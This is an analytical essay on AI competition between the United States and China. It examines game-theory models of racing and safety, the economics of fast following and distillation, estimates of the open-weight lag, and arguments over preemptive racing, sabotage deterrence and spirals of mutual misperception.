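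A laggard gambles on unsafe technology only when enmity is high and its technology is good enough to give it a fair chance of winning. Stafford and colleagues find that when both conditions hold, a race with a clear leader is more dangerous than a tie, because a laggard that catches up can compete with a safer version. When either condition fails, the laggard holds back and a tie is more dangerous. A moderate American lead could therefore be riskier than a tie, or than a lead so large that gambling was hopeless, if Beijing thought AGI was decisive, but much less dangerous if Beijing doubted it.

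Improving safety can also backfire in this model. In one example with fairly low enmity, both sides deploy the most powerful version they can build if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17 per cent. Above that, the laggard waits until it catches up, and above about 20 per cent the leader waits too. An improvement that cut the chance from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore make an eventual disaster more likely, because both sides would stop waiting.

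The same example suggests how much beliefs about danger could matter. A government that put the chance of disaster at 15 per cent might deploy immediately, while one that put it at 25 per cent would wait. But both sides in the model know the true chance, so we can't use the model to work out what each would do if it knew the other disagreed about the danger.

### When rising risk stops a race

Fear of disaster might also lead both sides to stop. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms that improve their technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. They think the model may also apply to the United States and China. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The chance in each period of a disaster that ends all profits grows as the leading technology advances. In the basic model, the risk comes only from pushing the technology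 forward, so the risk ends once both firms stop.

The firms have reason to continue as long as further progress raises profits proportionally faster than it exposes them to disaster. In one example, progress raises a firm's profits by 80 per cent per period when the two firms are level, with 50 percentage points of that coming from customers taken from the rival. The disaster rate starts at 0.2 per period and grows by 40 per cent a period, compounded continuously. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, they race for at most about 3.5 periods. Starting the disaster rate at 0.4 shortens that maximum to about 1.7 periods.

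Fudenberg and Koh get a different result when they assume that the danger remains after everyone stops. A firm that stops then avoids only the additional risk that further progress would create. It should stop when the proportional gain in profits from progress is no greater than

(growth in the disaster rate)/(discount rate + disaster rate).

Suppose progress raises profits by 30 per cent per period, the discount rate is 0.05 and the disaster rate is rising by 0.05 per period. If the disaster rate is now 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.5 and the firm should stop. If it is 0.25, the right-hand side is about 0.17 and the firm should continue. At the higher rate, the firm is less likely to survive to earn future profits, so a further rise in the rate reduces their expected value by less. If the disaster rate is high but no longer rising, the firm never has reason to stop.

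In this version, only growth in risk can stop a race, and a higher level of risk prolongs it. This result assumes that nobody can reduce the danger that already exists. In the later model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), safety research gradually catches up while firms pause, and a high level of risk favours restraint. Racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not when risk is low enough, and the reverse is true when risk is high enough. The assumption of permanent danger fits open-weight AI systems fairly well, because nobody can recall them. The later model is a better fit for systems that a lab can retrain or withdraw.

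*Racing to Ruin* also includes a version in which each firm fears that its rival is a type that will never stop. A government that thought AGI both decisive and perfectly safe would behave like that type. In the paper's illustrative example, a firm learns that its rival has stopped after an average delay of two periods. With these numbers, both firms race until disaster if each sees less than about a 9 per cent chance that the other is willing to stop. Between about 9 and 17 per cent, firms that are willing to stop may either stop at once or never stop. These thresholds are low because the danger in the example is extreme, with disaster coming after an average of one period of racing. If the danger were milder, firms would stop only if they saw a higher chance that their rival was willing to stop.

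### Private information and real disagreement

None of the four safety models describes two states that disagree about how much AGI is worth or when it will arrive. Their players are mostly uncertain about capabilities or about what the rival will do.

| Model | What players may not know | What players agree on |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Their own and others' capabilities | The cost of losing and how cutting corners causes disaster |
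| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Their own and the rival's capability | The cost of losing and the role of luck |
| Stafford and colleagues | How quickly each side will learn | The cost of losing, current knowledge and the risk of deploying |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | Whether the rival has stopped, or ever would | Profits and the disaster rate at each level of technology |

The Tullock contest allows rivals to value the prize differently, but it doesn't explain why they do. Emery-Xu and his colleagues also cite work by Robert Jervis, Andrew Kydd and James Fearon on arms races in which states are uncertain how much a rival values the prize. This work is closer to the AGI question, but a state can be certain of what its rival believes and still think the rival is wrong.

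The reason for a disagreement affects how a doubter should react when a believer spends heavily. Suppose an American lab has secret test results showing that AGI is near. Beijing hasn't seen them but knows they might exist. If Washington suddenly spends 25, Beijing should suspect that Washington knows something and raise its own estimate of the prize's value. If it becomes convinced the prize is worth 100, its best reply in the Tullock contest is also 25. The disagreement here comes from private information, so the two governments would agree if they shared what they knew.

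Alternatively, both governments may have read the same results, but Beijing considers them weak evidence about AGI because it doubts that AI can do much to speed up its own development. When Washington spends 25, Beijing learns that Washington is serious but sees no reason to change its view. It still values the prize at 25, so its best response is to spend nothing. The two governments have differing priors, meaning that they started with different probabilities and would disagree even with the same evidence. The same American spending could therefore lead Beijing to match it or to give up, depending on why Beijing had doubted AGI.

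The two governments probably disagree partly because they have different evidence and partly because they interpret the same evidence differently. American companies hold much of the best evidence about AI progress, so Beijing could learn something from their behaviour. But American forecasters with access to similar evidence still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, so sharing all of it probably wouldn't make the governments agree.

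Differing priors are harder to model because modellers usually assume that all players start with the same probabilities and differ only in what they have seen since. Emery-Xu and his colleagues, for instance, draw each state's capability from a range that both states know. That assumption determines what each state thinks about its rival, what it thinks the rival thinks about it, and so on. Without it, modellers have to choose Washington's probability of decisive AGI, Beijing's probability, Washington's guess about Beijing's, Beijing's guess about that guess, and more. They have little evidence to guide these choices, and with enough freedom in making them, they can explain almost any behaviour.

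Standard models assume that rivals start with the same probabilities, so they also rule out a lasting, open disagreement about AGI between Washington and Beijing. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people who start with the same probabilities can't continue to disagree once their conclusions are common knowledge.

The safety models' finding that a laggard competes less when it learns that it is far behind assumes that its view of the prize stays the same. An American demonstration of AI doing most AI research would show Beijing how far behind it was, but could also convince it that the prize was larger. In the Tullock contest, a doubter that came to value the prize at 100 would raise its effort from 4 to 25. Whether a demonstration calmed the race would depend on which effect was stronger, and none of the safety models includes both.

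The models by Armstrong, Emery-Xu, Stafford and their respective co-authors also begin with players already competing for a single prize. Emery-Xu and his colleagues acknowledge that they don't model the decision to enter, and note that most states have never started a nuclear weapons programme. But for a state that doubts AGI, the main question is whether to enter, and it may not think the race has a finishing line.

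## When doubt about AGI makes fast following rational

In the Tullock contest the loser gets nothing, so a country that doubts AGI can only put in less effort, and it usually loses. But a country that comes second in AI can still use the technology. A fast follower lets a rival fund the first breakthrough, then quickly copies or adapts it, and may end up better off than the leader.

The argument for following has four premises: copying costs less than inventing, copies arrive soon after the original, most of AI's value comes from using it, and no lead is permanent. Someone who thinks AGI will be decisive rejects the last premise, and would have reason to race even if the other three were true.

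### A break-even example

Suppose that leading costs 100 and following costs 20. If AGI is not decisive, the leader earns 150 and the follower 120. If it is decisive, a side that races has an even chance of winning 1,000 and a follower gets nothing. With p as the probability that AGI is decisive, the expected gains are

racing: 150(1 − p) + 500p − 100 = 50 + 350p

following: 120(1 − p) − 20 = 100 − 120p.

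A state that is sure AGI won't be decisive gains 100 by following and 50 by racing. The two are equal when p is 50/470, or about 11 per cent. At 20 per cent, racing is worth 120 and following only 76. So thinking that AGI probably won't be decisive is not enough to justify following. The state has to be fairly confident of it, unless its circumstances differ from those in the example:

| Change to the example | Following is better if p is below |
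|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| Leading costs 200 | 32% |
| A racer has a one-in-ten chance of winning | 71% |
| Both of these | any value |
| A follower can pay 80 more once AGI proves decisive, for a 30% chance of winning | 20% |
| A follower earns only 60 if AGI is not decisive | never |

A state with poor odds of winning the race should follow even if it thinks AGI is more likely than not to be decisive. If leading also costs it twice as much, it should follow even if it is certain that AGI will be decisive, because it would lose 100 on average by racing and only 20 by following. A fast follower therefore either doubts fairly firmly that AGI will be decisive or can't realistically lead.

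If the lag is so long that a follower's copies arrive too late to earn much, the follower should race or stay out, however much it doubts AGI (last row of the table).

### What copying costs

Data from Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, give a rough idea of how much a follower saves. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 on Epoch's index of general capability. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released almost six months later, scores 148, and Epoch estimates that its training took about an eleventh as much computation as GPT-5's. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and neither estimate includes failed experiments. Some of the saving comes from better methods, which OpenAI could also have used by then. Still, reaching a known level of capability seems to be much cheaper than reaching it first.

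One way to save money is distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Labs routinely do this to make small versions of their own large models. In CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, an analyst named McGuire describes attacks that query a rival's model hundreds of thousands or millions of times, and says that this reproduces much of an expensive training process at effectively no cost. That probably overstates the saving, since the attacker still needs a capable model of its own and the chips to train it.

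According to McGuire, the three leading American labs and the White House have all accused China of distillation on a massive scale. He adds that Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3, often identifies itself as Anthropic's Claude. This may be a sign of distillation, but a model can also learn to do this from the many Claude conversations on the internet, and the behavior doesn't show how much of K3's ability came from Claude. If the accusations are broadly right, Chinese labs are following cheaply partly because American labs sell access to their models, and the Americans could make that harder.

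### How long the lag is

Epoch finds that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones from January to May 2026. The highest-scoring open models in that period were Chinese, so this is a fair proxy for China's lag behind the United States. For each day, Epoch found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. If the open model had to score strictly higher than the leading model, the average lag would be six months.

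The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) finds a longer lag. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind, although the tests DeepSeek chose implied a lag of about two. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that model, released in June, about as capable as one OpenAI had released the previous December.

Other estimates cover only cyberattack skills. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) found a lag of four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for models released in most of 2025. The institute warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated a cyber lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, a newer Chinese model.

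| What was compared | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best open and closed models, general ability, January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | about 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, general ability | about 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber | 4–7 months | UK AISI |
| GLM-5.3, cyber | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

CAISI has a stake in the results. Its parent agency, NIST, says that CAISI evaluates Chinese models under the AI Action Plan and is meant to help advance American leadership in AI. But CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and the scores suggest why it estimates a longer lag. On a public science test, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91. On a programming test that CAISI had not published, they scored 44 and 60. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen.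 *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it notes that private testers sometimes run Chinese models through outside hosts that may degrade them.

Then in July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom that China lagged by six to eight months, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The same article reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked K3 behind only the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

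A week after Kimi K3's release, government testers found a large gap between it and the best American models in one field, cyberattacks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. In another test, the models tried to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. K3 never got as far as running its own code on the target, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

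The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the model's weakness, possibly because American labs block many requests for exploits, so anyone copying their models would get few such answers to train on. If so, a follower can be weeks behind on ordinary work and much further behind on tasks the leader blocks. A lag of four to eight months in general ability still seems the best estimate for most of 2026, which is short enough to make following worthwhile if AGI isn't decisive.

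### Whether the value comes from use

Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that most corporate AI work, such as summarising documents and answering customers, doesn't need the smartest model. In July 2026 Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of models. Its customers shop around, so this overstates China's share of the whole market, but it shows that models behind the frontier can still be in heavy demand.

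The political scientist Jeffrey Ding supports the same premise with historical evidence in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, change the balance of power by making many industries more productive, which takes decades. The country that spreads the technology most widely gains the most. Spreading it depends more on having many ordinary engineers than on having the best inventors. Germany led in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but Ding thinks the United States overtook Britain because it spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through its factories. Japan later took the lead in consumer electronics and some kinds of chips, but the United States used computers across more of its economy.

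Ding's thesis supports following only for a country that is good at spreading new technology, and he has argued elsewhere that China does this less well than its research record suggests. CSIS finds it unclear whether China has any advantage in diffusing AI. In a 2024 survey, 83 per cent of Chinese organisations and 65 per cent of American ones said they used generative AI, but in a 2025 McKinsey survey the shares using AI were almost equal. Later that year, Microsoft estimated that 15 per cent of working-age people in China used AI, compared with 26 per cent in the United States.

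China's advantage is clearer in factories, where it had about five times as many robots as the United States in 2024. Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire call China's approach "diffusion-forward" in a working paper summarised in HBS AI Institute's *The AI Race Goes Global*. In one of their cases, the city of Liuzhou invested 200 million yuan in the robot maker UBTECH, whose plant there reportedly went from its first Walker S2 robot to its thousandth in six months. They also find that AI use remains concentrated in Beijing and Shanghai, and warn that AI could worsen China's problem of making more than its consumers buy.

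A believer in AGI can accept Ding's history and deny that it applies. In his cases, countries had to train people to use the new technology, which slowed everyone down and gave followers time. AGI could do much of the engineering itself. If it did, a leader with enough chips, power and machines might spread it through the economy in a few years. Ding's cases are good evidence about AI that resembles electricity, but believers and doubters disagree about whether AGI will resemble it.

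### When the strategy fails

A follower needs the leader to keep selling its best models, or at least to publish how they work. Epoch notes that leading labs don't always release their most capable models, for reasons of safety, profit or competition. If a lab used its best model privately for six months, a rival four months behind the public frontier would really be ten months behind, and could not distil the private model. Labs normally sell their models because they need the revenue, but a leader that thought AGI was near and decisive might give up those sales. Fast following is therefore least reliable when the leader believes in AGI and is close to building it.

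The follower also needs chips, both to train AI and, if its gains come from use, to run it for millions of people and machines. Practitioners told Graylin and colleagues that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the best foreign ones. Huawei compensates by linking as many as 8,192 of its chips into one system, which helps with training but does much less to cut the cost of running a model. Chip controls could therefore leave China with good copies that it can't afford to use everywhere.

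Recursive self-improvement could also make a short lag matter much more. If AI research sped up tenfold, a follower still four months behind would lack progress that used to take 40 months. At the pace METR estimates for Anthropic, about twice the historical rate, the same lag would already mean missing eight months of progress at the old pace. Copying the leader's automated researcher would speed up the follower's own research, but by then the leader would have a better one, and probably more chips to run it on.

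We can't tell from the record so far whether this will happen. Epoch put the average lag at three months from 2023 to October 2025 and four months in early 2026, so Chinese labs have kept up with a fast-moving frontier. But they did so while people still did most of the research and the leaders sold access to their models. A follower that watched only the lag might see nothing wrong until it was too late to enter the race. In the example, the option to enter late raises the break-even probability only from 11 to 20 per cent.

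### Open weights, and whether China follows by choice

Publishing a model's weights suits a follower that is short of chips, because customers can run the model on their own hardware and developers abroad adapt it for free. Graylin found that Chinese labs earn little at home from text models and increasingly depend on foreign demand, and he thinks they are open more for commercial than political reasons. The Chinese lab Moonshot has published K3's weights, but its licence requires some companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

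Open weights also reduce what the leader can charge. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* describes customers switching to the cheaper Chinese models. In the example, cutting the leader's ordinary earnings from 150 to 130 raises the break-even probability from 11 to 14 per cent. Openness also helps the rival's models spread. Airbnb, for instance, uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service.

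Reports in July that Beijing was considering export limits on China's best models suggest that this policy may not last. Graylin offers three possible explanations for why lab leaders had felt no pressure to close their models: they had not yet heard about the plans, officials disagreed among themselves, or the planned limits were narrower than a general ban on open weights. Broad limits would cost the labs foreign revenue, and they have little domestic revenue to replace it.

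Some evidence suggests that China follows by choice. *China's AI Strategy* (Rinehart, 2025) cites an account of the 2024 session of China's legislature, where most delegates saw AGI as a distant goal, detached from the country's economic needs. It also reports that Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon asked a panel in Washington why the American lead had not been more destabilising. Krejsa suggested that if Xi believed what American labs say about AI, he should find even a small lead "nearly intolerable". Xi may not believe the labs, or he may believe them but see no way to take the lead yet.

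Chinese labs seem to be following more from constraint than by choice. They still want better chips and rely on Nvidia hardware abroad for frontier training. A China AI expert quoted in Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China's burgeoning AI efforts* (2026) called Moonshot's K3 an "ambitious, even risky" attempt to shed the image of Chinese models as a cheap alternative. Moonshot would be unlikely to take that risk if it were content to come second. CSET points out that many leading Chinese scientists expect embodied AI to reach an early form of AGI first, so China may be following in language models while trying to lead in embodied AI.

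Chinese labs therefore probably follow mostly because they have to, while the government's preference for adoption and domestic chips is partly a choice.

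## Whether a doubting rival is a reason to race now

If China is following in AI partly by choice, an American who expects AGI soon might think that a determined push now, before China tries its hardest, could put the United States out of reach. This is preemptive racing, which means speeding up now because you expect a rival to start racing later. The case for it has four premises: AGI is near, the first country to have it will gain a decisive advantage, the rival has not mobilised, and it will mobilise later. If all four are true, the leader should speed up before the rival mobilises.

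### Who makes the argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of this argument in June 2024, in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expected the Chinese Communist Party to "wake up" to AGI and then make an extraordinary effort to compete, building more power stations and data centres than the United States could and stealing the key algorithms from poorly secured American labs. He noted that in ten years China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total.

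Aschenbrenner compared a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the American technological advantage in the 1991 Gulf War, when the US-led coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. He thought a lead of a few months might be enough if AI began to improve itself very quickly. He also wanted the lead for safety, because the United States could use a two-year lead to stop for six months at a dangerous moment and check its systems, while a two-month lead would leave no margin. In his account, once an American victory was certain, Washington would offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits on dangerous technology.

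Anthropic's *2028* (2026) is just as urgent. It says people will probably look back on 2026 as America's "breakaway opportunity", and that the United States may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. But Anthropic assumes Beijing already wants to lead and lacks the chips, so it mainly recommends holding China back, with tighter chip controls and action against distillation. Both measures would also help Anthropic commercially.

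Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now wants to slow down as well. In January 2025, he described chip controls as "existentially important" in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that he still wants democracies to keep their lead over China and that pacing would not mean halting training. Aschenbrenner wanted to keep the lead until AI was rapidly improving itself, then use it for safety. Amodei's first reason for slowing is how fast AI has advanced since about the summer, so he may think it is time to use the lead that way.

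### A four-year lead

In an invented example, a believer that works quietly will have AGI in 4 years, and a doubter that carries on as usual will have it in 8. If the believer races openly, it finishes in 3 years, but it alarms the doubter, which then finishes in 3.5. Racing brings the believer's AGI forward by a year but cuts its lead from 4 years to six months.

If the rival will instead start racing today whatever the believer does, it needs 3.5 years. The believer then loses by six months if it works quietly and wins by six months if it races. Whether the believer should race therefore depends on what would make the rival start racing.

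The choice also depends on how much a narrow win is worth. A six-month lead is much closer to Aschenbrenner's two months than to his two years. Suppose the believer values winning by four years at 100, winning by six months at 60 and losing at 0. Racing wins by six months, so it is worth 60, and quiet work is better if there is more than a 60 per cent chance that the rival stays calm. A believer that cared only about coming first would race unless it was sure the rival would stay calm.

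The believer could also work quietly, watch the rival, and race only when the rival does. The table assumes that the believer notices at once when the rival starts racing, and that racing shortens the remaining work by the same proportion no matter when it starts.

| Believer's plan | Rival races only if alarmed | Rival starts today regardless | Rival starts in two years unless alarmed sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
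| Race openly now | 6 months ahead | 6 months ahead | 6 months ahead |
| Work quietly throughout | 4 years ahead | 6 months behind | about 7 months ahead |
| Work quietly, race when the rival does | 4 years ahead | 6 months ahead | about 13 months ahead |

Waiting does at least as well as racing in every column. Even if the rival starts today and the believer takes a year to notice, the believer still finishes three months ahead. The case for racing first therefore has to assume either that the believer would discover the rival's effort far too late or that the believer couldn't speed up on demand. The second assumption is plausible for power stations and chip factories. A government could build those early without declaring a race, though its rival would notice some of the construction.

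Waiting would be riskier if an alarmed rival could steal the leader's methods and finish within a year, because the leader would have little time to respond. But a rival could steal the results of an open race just as easily. Aschenbrenner's most urgent recommendation was to secure the labs. Better security protects the lead under any of the three plans, and would probably alarm Beijing less than a national crash programme.

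### What would wake Beijing

Aschenbrenner expected the same events to convince both governments: yearly leaps in ability, AI that does software engineers' work, fast-growing revenue and trillion-dollar data centres. If he is right, American officials can't keep Beijing calm by avoiding talk of a race. American companies sell their models openly and publish their spending every quarter, so the option of staying quiet in the example may not exist.

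But most of these events would happen as AGI got close, so a rival that waited for them would start late. In the example, the rival has to start within about the first 11 months to beat a believer that works quietly for the full four years. Aschenbrenner's account of how Beijing will come to take AGI seriously is therefore better support for his view that Beijing will eventually compete than for racing before it does.

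The evidence that Beijing will mobilise soon is thin, and some of the people who predict it stand to gain if Washington believes them. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement that Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, bought the day after he attended Trump's inauguration. In it, Wang told the president that America "must win the AI war". According to the article, technology companies have used the threat from China to argue against regulation since 2018, though they could still be right about what Beijing will do later.

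In 2025, Harry Krejsa asked a panel why Xi hasn't found the American lead intolerable. According to Rinehart, the panel largely left the question unanswered. Rinehart attributes Xi's calm to Beijing's emphasis on adoption. If Rinehart is right, a convincing demonstration of AGI's power might change Beijing's mind quickly.

The American lead may also have been too small to worry China. Krejsa himself called it tenuous, and a few months earlier DeepSeek had come close to the best American models in some respects. A fast follower can tolerate a lag of a few months, but it might react very differently to the one- or two-year lead that Anthropic wants.

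Or Beijing may already be alarmed but short of chips. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. In that case, if the United States raced openly, it would do little to make China go faster, because China would already be going about as fast as it can. Xi may also trust his nuclear weapons to protect China whoever builds AGI first, in which case he would worry only if AI threatened those weapons.

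Xi's calm is good evidence that not all American progress will make China race. It is much weaker evidence about how he would respond to a large American lead, because he hasn't faced one. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants, but there is little evidence to answer that. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that finds and exploits software flaws, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. He was only one analyst, but he was reacting to a working system rather than to forecasts of AGI, which had been around for years.

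### Slowing the rival instead

A believer could try to lengthen the rival's 3.5 years instead of shortening its own 4. If chip controls raised the rival's time to 6 years, the believer could work quietly and finish two years ahead, even if the rival started today.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) makes a similar case for slowing down. He puts the American advantage in AI compute at about nine to one and argues that it matters more than a few months' lead in research. As AI improves, more compute means more automated researchers and more experiments at once, so the United States could slow down now and still move faster later.

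He considers the objection that China might pool its compute when the United States can't. If five American companies split the American total equally, each would have less than twice as much as a single Chinese project that used all of China's compute. He also considers what would happen if chip controls failed during a slowdown. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that China could make good enough chips in large numbers within a few years, and that electricity would be the tighter limit. The Huawei estimates suggest he was too optimistic about Chinese chips, at least so far.

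Chip controls can also alarm China. Judging by the *Global Times*' hostile reaction to Amodei's essay, Beijing might still think the United States was racing if it slowed its own labs while cutting Chinese labs off from chips.

### Whether winning would be worth it

Supporters of racing often see the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent this view with payoffs of 3 each if neither side races, 2 each if both do, and 4 for a lone racer whose rival gets 0. They then lower the payoff to 1 each if both race, because racing makes catastrophe more likely. They also lower the lone racer's payoff to 3, because coming first may not give it enough of a lead to dominate anyone, so a side no longer gains by racing if its rival doesn't.

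With these payoffs, however, a state never does worse by racing if its rival's choice is fixed. If the rival refrains, the state gets 3 whether or not it races, and if the rival races, the state gets 1 by racing and 0 by refraining. The objection therefore depends on Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's further claim that racing makes the rival more likely to race. If restraint leaves a 40 per cent chance that the rival races, and racing makes it certain, restraint has an expected payoff of 1.8 and racing has 1. If the chance under restraint were 70 per cent, restraint's expected payoff would be 0.9, and racing would be slightly better. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against relying on the exact numbers, and they take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race.

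They also argue that racing undermines safety research. If racing doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Aschenbrenner's answer is for the leader to pause near the end, when it has time to do so. But a government that had raced for three years out of fear might find it very hard to stop with only six months to spare.

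Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating. Rendall and colleagues cite their warnings that a race could provoke an attack or lead developers to loosen safeguards, and that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home. Supporters of racing can reply that superintelligence brings these dangers whoever builds it, and that losing would add the danger of Chinese domination. That reply is reasonable if China would build superintelligence at about the same time anyway, but it is much weaker if China is a doubting rival, because American restraint might then delay superintelligence by years.

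Rendall and colleagues also doubt the last step of Aschenbrenner's plan. They say it assumes that China would let the United States reach superintelligence without starting a war, and that Washington could then intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable harm. They also question whether Washington would use its lead to improve safety, since the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what its makers intend.

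Aschenbrenner foresaw that a desperate China might attempt sabotage, and proposed offering Beijing a deal to prevent it. But Beijing would have to trust a US government that would soon be strong enough to break its promises. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is particularly plausible when a state can't credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others.

### Why a late convert might choose sabotage

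A state that races preemptively speeds up its own AGI work without interfering with its rival's. A state that attacks preventively tries to destroy or delay its rival's project before that project succeeds. A state that believes in AGI has little reason to attack one that doubts it, because the doubter has no serious AGI project to destroy. But if the doubter changes its mind late, it may have a strong reason to attack the believer.

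In the example, suppose the believer works quietly and the doubter becomes convinced after three and a half years. The believer is then six months from finishing, while the doubter would need about two years even if it raced. The doubter can't catch up by spending more, but it could finish at about the same time if it delayed the believer by 18 months.

A rival that came to believe in AGI late might prefer theft to sabotage, because theft would give it a powerful system of its own. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally reach only the second or third of five security levels, and that only the fifth would keep out a determined, well-resourced state. But theft would at best let the rival match the leader, and if the rival feared the leader's next model, it might want to stop the leader's work too.

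Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose using the threat of sabotage to deter states from building superintelligence. They published the proposal, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in the same year as Wang's advertisement about winning the AI war. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it, no state would try to build superintelligence because each would expect its rivals to derail the project by covert sabotage, open cyberattack or, as a last resort, physical attack. The proposal's proponents think sabotage would cost less than racing and be less likely to fail.

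Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such deterrence could buy time but doubt it would last. Better algorithms and chips would eventually let a state build superintelligence without an enormous data centre that others could target. Cyberattacks may also be too weak, since few have done much damage, even between states at war. If the leader secured its systems well, rivals would have only missiles left, and they might strike the wrong building. They also cite critiques of the proposal's limits by David Abecassis, and by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney.

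Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. They add that political leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a preventive war, so a rival's doubt gives the country that is ahead in AI some protection. But they think a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it could see that the other side's AI was rapidly improving itself.

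Deterrence by sabotage therefore works poorly between a country that believes in AGI and one that doubts it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that it works only if the important actors already believe in it. A believer won't expect sabotage from a rival that sees nothing worth stopping, so the threat of sabotage gives it no reason to hold back. If the rival then changes its mind, the believer may not find out until the first attack.

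## How misreading a rival can create the race that was feared

A state that speeds up because it expects its rival to race may give the rival a reason to start racing. The political scientist Robert Jervis explained how this can happen in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), which contrasts two models of how conflicts grow.

### Spirals and deterrence

In the spiral model, both states mainly want to be safe. One builds weapons to protect itself, which makes the other less safe, so the other builds weapons too. Leaders know their own intentions are defensive and assume the rival knows it as well. They therefore see no innocent reason for the rival's build-up and take it as a sign of aggression. Threats make this worse, while reassurance can help. The usual example is Europe before 1914.

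In the deterrence model, one state wants to expand and is looking for weakness. Concessions encourage it to demand more, and only firmness stops it. Many people drew this lesson from the 1930s. Jervis argued that people who disagree about which model applies usually disagree about what the rival wants. A policy based on the wrong model backfires, because firmness confirms a frightened state's fears and concessions embolden an ambitious one.

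A government that isn't sure whether its rival is frightened or ambitious has to weigh the risk of pressing hard against a frightened rival against the risk of holding back with an ambitious one. Suppose holding back is worth 3 if the rival is frightened and 0 if it is ambitious, while pressing hard is worth 1 if the rival is frightened and 2 if it is ambitious. Pressing hard is then better if the chance that the rival is ambitious is above 50 per cent. A government that thinks AGI is decisive might value holding back with an ambitious rival at −10, which lowers the threshold to about 14 per cent. Such a government may press hard even if it thinks the rival is probably just frightened, so it is more likely to start a spiral of competition.

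Chip controls don't fit the deterrence model very well. A deterrent threat is conditional, but the American controls apply whether or not China is racing to AGI, so they don't reward it for holding back. They work by denying China computing power, which can make sense against either kind of rival if the controls take away more capability than they prompt China to add. If they doubled the cost of compute and alarmed Beijing into tripling its spending on it, China would end up with 50 per cent more compute than it would have had without them.

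### From a mistaken belief to a race

Suppose country A wrongly thinks that country B is racing to AGI. A cuts off B's supply of chips and speeds up its own work. B had doubted AGI, but now infers that A expects it to bring a decisive advantage, and mobilises to build it too. A takes this as proof that it was right. By then B really is racing, so A may never discover its mistake.

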